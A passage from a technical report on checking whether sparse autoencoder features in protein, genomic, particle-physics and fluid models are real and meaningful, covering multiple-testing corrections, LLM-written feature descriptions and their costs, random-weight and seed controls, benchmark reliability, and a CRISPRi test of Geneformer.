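If that happens at rank 10,000, the cut-off is 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times looser than Bonferroni's.

Neither correction accounts for related sequences. Suppose 1% of proteins have a certain domain, and a latent is active on ten proteins that all have it. If the ten are unrelated, the probability of this by chance is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and the match passes any correction. If they are near-copies of one protein, the team has only one observation, with a probability of 0.01. Swiss-Prot contains many groups of near-copies.

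Choosing the best of 400 concepts and five cut-offs also inflates the winning F1, so the team has to measure it again on proteins not used in the choice. Simon and Zou did this, but they split their proteins at random, so close relatives could land in both halves. Their labels held up on new sequences but may not hold up on new protein families.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much relatives in the training set can help. The study trained a simple classifier on Biohub's layer 60 latents to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes, again with a random split. The right class was among the top five guesses for 88.5% of the 974 test proteins, but for 62.1% of the 123 for which BLASTp, the standard search for related sequences, found no relative in the training set. Those 123 may be harder for other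 reasons too, but a project looking for new enzymes should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

The same study shows why the team should find relatives by alignment. Hu and colleagues also measured similarity by counting shared three-residue fragments, which put 594 test proteins in the least similar group. BLASTp still ranked the right class in its top five for 92.6% of them, so most evidently had recognisable relatives.

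A sound procedure is to cluster the annotated proteins by alignment and split them into two halves, keeping each cluster whole. The first half is used to choose one concept and cut-off for each latent, and the second to test that choice. This leaves at most 16,384 final tests, for which the Bonferroni level is 3 × 10⁻⁶. Scores for rare concepts will still be uncertain. Simon and Zou accepted concepts with as few as 11 domains, and at that size the estimated recall has a standard error of 0.15 if the true recall is 0.5.

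The team should also shuffle the annotations between clusters and repeat the whole search. If 2,000 latents pass with the real annotations and 40 with the shuffled ones, about 2% of the labels are probably chance matches. Running ESMC 6B on 50,000 proteins takes about eight minutes and costs 40 cents, and the counting costs even less, so cost is no reason to skip this check.

### Descriptions from a language model

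Annotation matching can only choose from a fixed list of concepts. A language model can combine them, or describe a pattern that has no entry. Simon and Zou tried this on 1,200 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

1. For each latent, they chose about 40 proteins, from inactive to strongly active.
2. They gave Claude a table with each protein's Swiss-Prot entry, the latent's highest activation, and the positions and identities of the active residues.
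3. Claude wrote a description and a one-sentence summary.
4. Claude then received the entries of other proteins, without activations, and used the description to predict the latent's highest activation in each.

The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72, which corresponds to about half of the variance. The sample excluded latents with too few strongly active proteins, so this figure doesn't cover the rarest ones. Prediction accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11), so the descriptions may help with latents that annotation matching cannot label.

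A description can score well by identifying the right proteins and still be wrong about which residues matter. The summary for latent 4616 describes conserved glycines in collagens and GTP-binding motifs, and it scored 0.76. Simon and Zou's own analysis showed that the latent responds to a glycine at every third position, which the summary leaves out. The test couldn't detect this omission because it covered only the highest activation in each protein.

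Onkar Gujral and colleagues also used written descriptions of features in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, from MIT News, gives the example of a unit that detects proteins that carry ions or amino acids across membranes. The properties the team found most often were protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. These descriptions, too, are mostly of whole proteins.

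For ESMC, Biohub used AI agents that match each latent to known biology in protein databases and summarise the result. Hu and colleagues identify the language model as GPT-5 and give counts for eleven categories. The largest are structural motifs (3,096 latents), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254), and the eleven counts add up to 16,113 of the 16,384 latents. Their preprint dates the ESMC release four months too early, so the counts are worth checking against Biohub's own feature table.

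If the counts are right, over 98% of the latents have a biological category, a far higher share than matching against Swiss-Prot has labeled in other dictionaries. ESMC is much larger than the ESM-2 model that Simon and Zou studied, which may explain part of the difference. But an agent told to describe a latent will nearly always produce a description, and Biohub's model card gives no accuracy score for the descriptions. Hu and colleagues warn of errors and oversimplifications.

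They also offer some support for the descriptions, since the latents most informative about each enzyme class had sensible ones. For hydrolases, the top latent's description was about the catalytic site of a common hydrolase fold. However, that latent supplies only about 1% of the information needed to identify an enzyme's class. Such a small share is normal for a narrow latent, but it makes the result a weak test of the description's wording.

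A name can prove only partly accurate when tested on new data. Evo 2's developers linked latent 19746 to prophages, virus genomes that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this latent on other genomes. It was active in the right regions of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average Matthews correlation (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. The name is broadly right, but not reliable enough to use on a single genome without checking.

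### What the descriptions cost

Language models made naming features cheap several years ago. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 short texts for each latent and estimated that a million descriptions would cost $200. That estimate looks low, because their scoring figures imply a price of about 35 cents per million tokens, and at that price the example texts alone would cost over $440 for a million latents. By either figure, describing 16,384 latents would have cost less than $10.

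Scoring the descriptions cost far more. The table converts their figures, which assume 100 examples per latent, to a dictionary of 16,384.

| Scoring method | Task for the language model | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick the texts that activate the latent | $96 | $900 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked words are the active ones | $110 | $1,020 |
| Simulation, all at once | Predict the activation on every token | $590 | $5,200 |
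| Simulation, token by token | The same, one token at a time | $3,100 | $36,000 |

Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The equivalent for proteins would be to mark some residues and ask whether the feature is active on them, which Simon and Zou's test left out. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since each misses different errors.

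They also found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were precise but failed on weaker activations, while descriptions based on the full range were sometimes too broad to be useful. Claude's descriptions scored little better than Llama's, and both were about as good as a person's.

This estimate for the running example assumes 10,000 tokens per latent, which is enough for 40 proteins with about 200 tokens of metadata each, but not for their full sequences as well. For 16,384 latents, that comes to about 164 million tokens. List prices vary widely between models and change often, so the estimate uses $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which reproduce Paulo and colleagues' figures for Claude. If 500 of the 10,000 tokens are output, the descriptions cost $590. Detection scoring would add about $900, for a total of roughly $1,500.

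In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing explanations for latents in Google's Gemma-2 models and write inputs to test them. This gave better explanations than describing each latent in one attempt. In a protein model, an agent could use proteins whose cysteines pair up but bind no metal to test whether a latent represents "zinc-binding cysteine" or "cysteine near another cysteine". Twenty rounds per latent would cost about $12,000 for the whole dictionary, or $144 for the 200 latents that matter most.

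Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Regexes* that free-text descriptions can be vague and inconsistent. They use a structured language instead, which was equally accurate on text models. Biologists already use a similar notation for short motifs. The pattern GXXXXGK[TS], where X is any residue and [TS] means T or S, describes the phosphate-binding loop from the start of this section, and a program can check it against every activation.

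### When a latent has no label

Under annotation matching, a latent scores well only if someone has already found and recorded the same thing. A latent that represents something new therefore scores poorly, even though it may be what a biologist is looking for.

Gaps in a database can leave even a perfect detector without a label. If Swiss-Prot lists 60% of the real sites, a latent active on every real site and nowhere else has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. If it lists 30%, the F1 is 0.46 and the latent gets no label. *RumiFold*'s label scores are lower bounds for this reason. Databases cover short motifs especially poorly. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of such motifs in eukaryotes had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding them by experiment is slow.

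A latent's apparent error can reveal a missing database annotation. Simon and Zou found a latent that marks one residue in the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated the latent had the annotation except one. InterPro, another database, listed the motif for that protein, so the first database was missing an annotation for biology that was already known.

Other unlabelled latents are artefacts. They may reflect a quirk of the sample, or a simple sequence pattern that would appear even with an untrained model. Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, trained new dictionaries, and still found hundreds of latents for single amino acids. None matched a more complex concept, but label scores don't always separate trained models from random ones this clearly.

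A team should check, in order, whether a single amino acid or a simple repeat explains the latent, whether the proteins that activate it all come from one family or sequencing project, and whether another database explains it. If none of these accounts for the latent, and it marks residues in similar positions in the structures of unrelated proteins, it is worth an expert's time.

*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses annotations to guide the dictionary's training, and reports more biologically relevant latents than earlier methods. This approach may be convenient for a team that needs good detectors of known properties, but it makes less sense for discovering new ones. The annotations used in training also can't serve as an independent test of the labels.

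### Expert time and existing tools

Projects rarely publish how many hours experts spend naming features, so the estimates below are guesses. They are for a new ESMC 6B dictionary, which would need its own descriptions because Biohub's don't carry over to latents from another training run.

| Task | Working days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster the annotated proteins, match the latents and run the shuffled control | 3 | $2,400 |
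| Generate and score descriptions | 2 | $1,600, plus $1,500 for the language model |
| Expert review of 100 latents, at 20 minutes each | 4 | $3,200 |
| Total | 9 | $8,700 |

Half of the latents in the expert's sample should be chosen at random, and the other half should be the ones that the project's conclusions depend on. If 10 of 50 random descriptions are wrong, the error rate for the dictionary is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to decide whether the descriptions are usable for searching.

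Annotation matching is mature for proteins, and a team can adapt InterPLM's public code by adding a split by cluster. Paulo and colleagues' open library, delphi, describes features and scores the descriptions, but the team has to replace its text examples with proteins and their metadata. For cell models, the team can use standard software for gene-function enrichment. For physical fields, the team has to write its own matching code and decide which quantities to calculate. A physicist's judgement is more useful here than a larger language model.

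## Checking on the computer that a feature is real and matters

The names in the team's dictionary of latents can be wrong in ways that a database match won't reveal. A latent may appear in only one training run, respond to something so simple that an untrained network would represent it too, or detect a real property that the model never uses. The team can test for all three problems with the model and data it already has, before paying for a laboratory experiment.

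### Six checks, in rising order of cost

The check that needs the fewest resources is the held-out test from the naming stage, in which the team chooses a latent using one set of proteins and measures it on another. This exposes latents that matched a concept by luck.

The team also needs two simple baselines. The first is a classifier given only the input, such as a residue and its ten nearest neighbours in the sequence, to test whether the model adds anything. The second is a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's raw activations, to test whether the SAE adds anything. If the probe finds zinc sites much better than any latent does, ESMC represents zinc binding but the SAE hasn't isolated it in a single latent.

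Matched controls account for nuisance variables, which are properties that happen to accompany the one under study. Suppose a latent is active on every cysteine. Cysteines make up a little over 1% of residues, so this latent separates zinc-binding cysteines from all other residues with an AUC of about 0.99. Its AUC falls to 0.5, the level of chance, when the comparison is with cysteines that bind nothing. The team should therefore compare positive and negative examples matched for residue type, protein length and, as far as the data allow, protein family.

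Retraining the dictionary with new seeds shows whether a latent depends on one random starting point. The latents come out in a different order each time, so the team has to match them by direction. In 2,560 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), so a match at 0.8 is not due to chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE with another seed. A latent that doesn't recur may still be real, because another dictionary may split the same concept in two. Recurrence also doesn't show that the team has named a latent correctly.

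For the random-weights control, the team replaces ESMC's weights with random numbers, collects new activations, trains new dictionaries and labels the features again. Any labels that still appear come from the input or the architecture, not from anything ESMC learned. The random numbers in each weight matrix should have the same average and spread as the originals, or the activations may be on a very different scale.

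The last check, causal intervention, finds features that the model represents but doesn't use. The team changes the latent and measures the effect on the output. As a comparison, it does the same to other latents that are active about equally often, since removing any latent may do some damage.

The table gives planning estimates for the running example. The last row assumes 100 named latents, 20 control latents per named latent, and 500 proteins. It also relies on the patching code from the tracing stage.

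| Check | What it rules out | Working days | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Luck in choosing the latent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Simple baselines | Credit that belongs to the input or the raw activations | 1 | 0.1 |
| Matched controls | Nuisance variables | 1 | 0 |
| Five seeds | Accidents of one training run | 1 | 1.5 |
| Five dictionaries on a randomised ESMC | Structure that needs no training | 1.5 | 4.8 |
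| Intervention with controls | Features the model doesn't use | 3 | 0.7 |
| Total | | 8 | 7.1 |

The ten training runs take about 3 of those 7 H100-hours, and running the randomised model takes another 3.3. The original activations and 20 training runs took about 9 H100-hours, so checking the dictionary needs nearly as much compute as building it. The compute for checking costs only about $21, compared with $6,400 for staff time. The training plan already includes four of the five seeds, so the actual extra cost is slightly lower.

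These GPU times assume efficient code. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training each dictionary on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older GPU. If that time includes running the text model Gemma-2-2B, their code reached about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, an eighth of the speed assumed here. Even if every check ran that slowly, the total would be about 57 GPU-hours, or $170.

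Five dictionaries trained on one randomised network are all affected by the same set of random weights. It would be better to randomise ESMC five times and train one dictionary on each version. With a buffer of 40 million residues, running all five versions takes 1.3 H100-hours, though the dictionaries for the trained model should then use a buffer of the same size.

### PolarBERT, a protocol to copy

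*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* applies most of these checks to one scientific model, PolarBERT. The model receives each IceCube event as a list of up to 127 light pulses, each with a time, a charge, a sensor number and a flag. The flag marks "auxiliary" pulses, which are more likely to be noise because no neighbouring sensor on the same string recorded light within a microsecond. PolarBERT summarises the event in 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from. The head has no other input, so no information about the event can bypass an intervention on these numbers.

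The researchers divided a million simulated events into five non-overlapping sets. They used 75% to train the dictionary, 10% to choose its settings, 7% to find candidate latents, 6% to test them and 2% for interventions. They chose the dictionary without looking at physical labels and fixed the pass marks before each test. The dictionary had 1,024 latents, with 16 active on an average event. Replacing the 256 numbers with their reconstruction moved the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, while replacing them with the average over all events moved it by 56°. A poor reconstruction therefore can't explain the negative results that follow.

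The researchers looked for latents for "clean" events, which have few auxiliary pulses. They ranked candidates and then compared events matched on pulse count, total charge, number of non-auxiliary pulses and true direction. The table shows four of the candidates.

| Latent | AUC | Clean events among its top 1%, relative to their overall share | Lowest AUC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
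| 640 | 0.913 | 15.4 times | 0.818 | Accepted |
| 1006 | 0.698 | 14.9 times | 0.699 | Accepted as secondary |
| 751 | 0.631 | 6.1 times | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 946 | 0.601 | 15.2 times | 0.510 | Rejected |

Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would have named latent 946 "clean events" with as much confidence as latent 640. But latent 946 performs no better than chance after matching. Latent 640 also did well on the held-out test events, with an AUC of 0.911 before matching and 0.787 after. It responds to brightness too, so the researchers call it "bright-clean".

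Matching fails when the groups being compared hardly overlap on the matched variable. For the latent for auxiliary-dominated events, the researchers tried to match events on their number of non-auxiliary pulses, but clean and auxiliary-dominated events differ so much in that number that no usable pairs remained. Protein researchers will have the same trouble whenever a concept occurs in only one protein family.

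Four dictionaries trained with different seeds all had a bright-clean latent, and it passed every control in three of them. The auxiliary latent passed every control in only one dictionary and was missing from another. The researchers therefore draw conclusions only about roles that recur across dictionaries, not about individual latents.

The simple baselines did well. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels, found much the same axis of quality and brightness. It was worse than latent 640 at identifying clean events (0.846 against 0.911) and about equal for auxiliary ones. A linear probe distinguished events with large direction errors from those with small ones (AUC 0.925), while no single latent passed the tests for this. The last layer's dictionary also had no valid latent for depth in the ice, but a dictionary at layer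 2 had one with an AUC of 0.986, so failing to find a concept in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Removing the bright-clean latent changed the direction error by 0.034°, about the same as removing unrelated latents (0.024°). Removing all 194 latents that became less active as the share of auxiliary pulses rose had no effect, and writing clean-event values into auxiliary events didn't change the predictions either. PolarBERT's direction head evidently makes almost no use of these concepts. It does depend on one latent that is active on many events. Removing that latent raised the error by 11° to 15°, but it failed the controls and has no clear physical meaning.

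Using a single seed could have misled the researchers. In one of the four dictionaries, removing the family of clean-event latents changed the output by about 10°, because the family happened to include a latent that the reconstruction depends on. A team with only that dictionary might have wrongly reported that the direction head relies on event quality.

The researchers then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the direction error would be. This time the bright-clean latent mattered in all four dictionaries. Removing it from the reference dictionary raised the predicted error (plus one degree) by about 36%, and removing the whole clean family more than doubled it. Whether a model uses a feature therefore depends on which output is tested. A latent that has no effect on ESMC's amino-acid predictions could still affect the predictions of a structure predictor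 built on ESMC.

Keeping the 20% of events with the lowest error predicted by the second head reduced the median error from 51.3° to 3.15°, compared with 20.2° for keeping the events with the highest charge. A linear model on the same 256 numbers reached 3.16°. Neither the head nor the linear model needs the SAE's dictionary, so the SAE identified the physical properties the head relies on but didn't improve the selection.

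The protocol lacks a random-weights control, which matters because brightness and the share of auxiliary pulses are simple totals over the input that an untrained network might also preserve. PolarBERT is also small. If its eight layers have the usual proportions, they contain about 6 million parameters, and one pass of the training events through the autoencoder would take an H100 a few milliseconds. The protocol should work unchanged on ESMC, but latents may pass at different rates there.

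### A less clear result from Walrus

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald had a harder problem with Walrus, since a fluid has no list of labelled events. They chose shear flow, where neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, as a simple case, and compared which latents Walrus used as the simulation's settings changed. Some groups of latents kept similar roles across several settings, but the pattern was intermittent and didn't match the standard ways physicists break down a flow. Walrus also systematically made structures too spread out or too concentrated, and the researchers linked some of these errors to changes in which latents were active.

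There are at least three possible explanations. Walrus may describe shear flow in its own way, the dictionary may have split up a simpler description, or the relevant quantities may be clearest at another layer, as depth was in PolarBERT. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald list how to separate stable structure from artefacts as an open question. Training dictionaries with other seeds, at other layers and on a randomised Walrus would help to answer it. Choosing latents by enstrophy can also miss important ones, because a latent unrelated to swirling motion would rank low however much it mattered to the prediction.

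### How far to trust standard scores

Running a standard benchmark may not replace this work. The main one is SAEBench, a set of tests for dictionaries trained on text models. Chanin, one of its developers, ran each test five times on the same dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. The last column shows how far apart two scores from single runs must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

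| Test | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | Accuracy on 113 classification datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Accuracy on five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether written descriptions predict activity | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
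| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether removing latents removes a planted bias | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether removing latents harms only the intended classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests have worse problems than noise. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better. Chanin also built artificial data with known features and a perfect dictionary for them. On spurious correlation removal, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. He recommends against using either test.

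Even the better tests are often unreliable for the choices teams usually face. Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs. Four of those seven were plain measures of reconstruction. On several of the unreliable scores, each seed had a different best design. If a team trains one dictionary at k = 32 and another at k = 64, the higher score may only reflect a luckier seed. Average scores can also hide failures on unusual inputs, as Goodfire's experiments with low-precision training showed.

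These tests all use text, so none of them runs on a protein model without changes. The design to imitate is that of sae-probes, which uses many classification tasks and fits each classifier carefully. Swiss-Prot could supply hundreds of tasks. The team can set its own threshold by scoring one dictionary five times and multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by 3.93. If the standard deviation is 0.01, score differences below about 0.04 mean little.

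A reliable test can still give high scores to a poor dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common features. This supports the choice of TopK for the running example but suggests that its rare features need separate checks.

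Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary dictionaries with versions in which they froze some parts, fully or partly, at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored close to ordinary dictionaries on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

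This is a useful warning, but "random" is too strong for the soft-frozen version. Its rule let each direction turn by up to 37°, which in 2,304 dimensions is enough for a latent to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction training favours. Fixing the directions completely lowered a JumpReLU dictionary's explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and a BatchTopK dictionary's causal editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The sparse probing score hardly changed, so it is the least able to distinguish learned directions from random ones.

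### What an untrained model already contains

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the text model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with trained and with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary and tried to recognise where they were active. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance when the trained model was given random noise in place of each word's usual vector, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

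They suggest that a random network may simply preserve the sparse structure of its input. If an input vector is a sum of a few feature directions, h = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight table W gives:

Wh = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can recover them even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found similar behaviour in small random networks with such steps.

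Heap and colleagues did find that each latent in a random model tended to respond to one or a few word pieces, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The paper also cites experiments on chess, where trained models gave much better dictionaries than random ones.

The result carries over only partly to proteins. In Simon and Zou's test with shuffled ESM-2 weights, database labels separated trained from random models. But the measure that worked for text could mislead a protein team. A latent for zinc-binding cysteines represents something far more complex than a latent for cysteine in general, yet both respond to only one amino acid. A better test is how well the residue and its near neighbours predict the latent's activity. If they predict it almost perfectly, the latent may not require a trained model.

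This report has no comparable control for Evo 2, Geneformer or Walrus. One would be most useful for physics models, because patches of their input already contain quantities such as brightness or average pressure. A latent that tracks one of these quantities is little evidence of what the model learned in training unless the randomised model has no such latent.

### When a matched latent is never active

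Researchers sometimes look for a latent by finding the direction of a concept, perhaps with a probe, and taking the latent whose direction is closest. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that this can fail in a toy model that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but two of those latents were never active when their feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 18 features had a latent that similar, and three of those latents were never active when their feature was present.

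Both failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions, d and −d, and the SAE had one latent for both. The encoder sets negative values to zero, so the latent was active for the first feature and never for the second. In one of the two cases, a match that ignored the sign gave the second feature a similarity of 0.9997 to the latent. Removing the latent had no effect on that feature, but forcing the latent to a negative value changed the feature's output 310 times as much as the other features' outputs. A latent can therefore work for steering a model but be useless for monitoring it.

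The paper's abstract gives a much worse figure, up to 77%. It comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of the 22 features in the poor SAE, most of which hadn't passed the similarity threshold. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published dictionary for GPT-2. Only seven passed a looser threshold, and one of those had a latent that was never active. The samples are small and come from one researcher, so the mechanism is more convincing than any of the rates.

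Teams that name latents by when they are active, as Simon and Zou did, avoid this error. It can still occur when they match latents between seeds, so the matching should account for the sign. Before any intervention, teams should check how often a latent is active on known examples, which takes one pass over data they already have.

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, by changing the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample with two components. The first varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but normally stays at zero. Suppose the activation is (3, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. Patching the first activation into the second along the diagonal between the two axes changes (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5). The output changes because the second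 component is now 1.5, a value it never takes in normal use. Checking whether the component that affects the output also varies in unedited runs guards against this mistake.

### The dispute over usefulness

Some researchers doubt that SAEs are worth the trouble, and Chanin summarises the main evidence from text models. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on raw activations, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. In AxBench, a comparison of ways to steer a model, SAEs did worse than prompting and difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Google DeepMind then reported similar results on a safety-related detection task and gave SAE research lower priority, though it continued some work on SAEs and released Gemma Scope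 2 later that year.

The size of the gap between SAEs and simpler methods depends on how they are compared. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one study that favored SAEs compared SAE classifiers with a baseline that used only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues improved how the baseline combined tokens, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank. In a test of steering a model's output language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents, but the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

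Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can detect only what somebody has already thought to label. Researchers can use a dictionary to find candidates to explore without labelling anything first. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that this use can go beyond any predefined prediction task.

For detecting known properties, the criticism largely applies to scientific models too. A probe found PolarBERT's errors better than any single latent did, and a classifier built on Evo 2 was slightly better at finding prophages than the latent named for them. There are exceptions, such as the genomic study in which SAE features usually beat the raw activations. A biologist with a thousand labelled zinc sites should still start with a probe, which takes an afternoon to train. The steering results carry over less well because prompting, the strongest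 alternative, is impossible with a model like ESMC that takes no written instructions. Difference-in-means is still an option, since it works on any activations.

The reply about discovery is reasonable, but there is still little evidence for it in science. In the PolarBERT study, the dictionary found 207 latents whose activity rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle, and 61 that varied with its horizontal direction. None of these latents passed the matched controls. The horizontal pattern probably came from an uneven sample of events. Physicists already knew the concepts that did pass, brightness and cleanliness. A team that wants to discover something new should expect to reject most of its candidates, and should also run PCA, which also needs no labels and takes almost no compute.

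### How mature the checks are

Benchmarks are the least mature part of this checking. SAEBench works only on text, two of its tests are unreliable, and the better ones can't distinguish between similar dictionaries. A scientific team has to build its own benchmark from labelled data, which is realistic for proteins but a research project for fluids. Until it has one, the team can use reconstruction on held-out data and a large set of classification tasks to reject a bad dictionary, but not to choose between two good ones.

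Held-out sets, matching, new seeds and random weights are ready-to-use controls that rely on ordinary statistics and repeated training, and a team can start from the PolarBERT code. The team has to choose nuisance variables that suit its own field, which takes scientific knowledge but very little programming. A project that can run only some of these controls should at least include matching and a second seed, since those two caught the most misleading results in PolarBERT.

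The software for causal tests is also mature, and a team can reuse it on any model where hooks work. There is less agreement on how to interpret the results. With 20 controls and a pass threshold of two standard deviations, about five of 200 latents with no special effect would pass by chance. The team should therefore also set a minimum effect size in advance, as the PolarBERT researchers did.

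## Testing findings against experiments

Every check so far tests a claim about the model. A team might show that ESMC represents zinc binding in a particular latent and uses that latent to predict cysteines. Those results would not establish whether an unstudied protein that activates the latent binds zinc.

### Why a correct account of a model can be wrong about nature

Suppose gene C switches on genes A and B. A model trained to fill in missing genes will learn to predict B from A, because their activity rises and falls together. A team could find the latent for A, remove it, and see the prediction for B get worse. The team would be right about how the model works, but if a biologist switched off A in a living cell, B's activity would not change, because only C controls it.

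The way people collect data can mislead a model too. If a hospital processes blood from patients on one machine and blood from healthy people on another, a model can learn to recognise the machine. A model may also make errors. Walrus, for example, makes some structures too spread out, and even a perfect explanation of why it does so would not describe how real fluids behave.

Outside evidence is most useful when it doesn't share the training data's biases. Database annotations are a fairly weak test, since curators often assign them by sequence similarity, which the model has also learned. Experiments that change something and record the result are much better. The post *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* argues that biology is a good place to develop interpretability methods because CRISPR experiments show what happens when a gene is altered.

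### The Geneformer and scGPT atlas

The clearest test of this kind is in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, by Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen. He trained TopK dictionaries on all 18 layers of the 316-million-parameter Geneformer and all 12 layers of scGPT. The Geneformer activations came from 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT activations came from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. Kendiukhov released the dictionaries, the code and two browsable atlases, so a team working on Geneformer doesn't have to train its own dictionaries.

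The atlases contain 82,525 active latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each latent, Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes that activated it most with five biological databases, and found at least one significant match for 52.4% of the Geneformer latents and 31.0% of the scGPT latents. One latent, for example, is most active on genes for cell division.

Two of the paper's headline figures are less impressive than they sound. The paper concludes that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, but that is the total across 18 separate dictionaries, each with 4,608 latents because Kendiukhov set the size at four times the model's width. The paper also describes 99.8% of the latents as invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a relative of PCA. The comparison used only the 50 strongest SVD directions at each layer and counted a match only when the cosine similarity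 was above 0.7. At most two perpendicular latents can be that close to the same direction. These latents are nearly perpendicular, so about 98% would have failed to match regardless of what Geneformer had learned.

The latents did fairly well when tested on the model itself. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated latents at layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and compared the change in output for genes that matched the latent's annotation with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 latents exceeded 2. In scGPT the median was 0.98, which means no specific effect. However, that test set every gene's expression value to 1.0 instead of using the cells' real values, so it is weak evidence about scGPT.

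He then tested Geneformer against published data from CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a technique that turns down one chosen gene in a cell:

1. He took 100 genes that other researchers had turned down in K562 cells. Of these, 48 were transcription factors, which control other genes and have known targets listed in a database called TRRUST.
2. He ran 20 cells for each gene through Geneformer and recorded which latents at layer 11 changed significantly compared with untreated cells.
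3. For each transcription factor, he checked whether the top genes of those latents included more of its known targets than chance would explain.

Turning down a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of the 100 cases, so Geneformer's activations clearly reflect that the cell has changed. But the response matched the known target genes for only three of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%, compared with the goal of 30% that Kendiukhov had set.

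A dictionary trained only on K562 leukaemia cells might lack latents for many transcription factors, so he trained new dictionaries on an equal mix of K562 and the immune, kidney and lung cells.

| Dictionary trained on | Layer | Transcription factors with a specific response |
|---|---|---|
| K562 | 11 | 3 of 48 |
| K562 and other tissues | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| K562 and other tissues | 5 | 4 of 48 |
| K562 and other tissues | 11 | 5 of 48 |
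| K562 and other tissues | 17 | 1 of 48 |

None of the five that passed at layer 11 with the mixed dictionary were among the original three. If the test used the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about two passes among 48, so even the few passes may be false positives.

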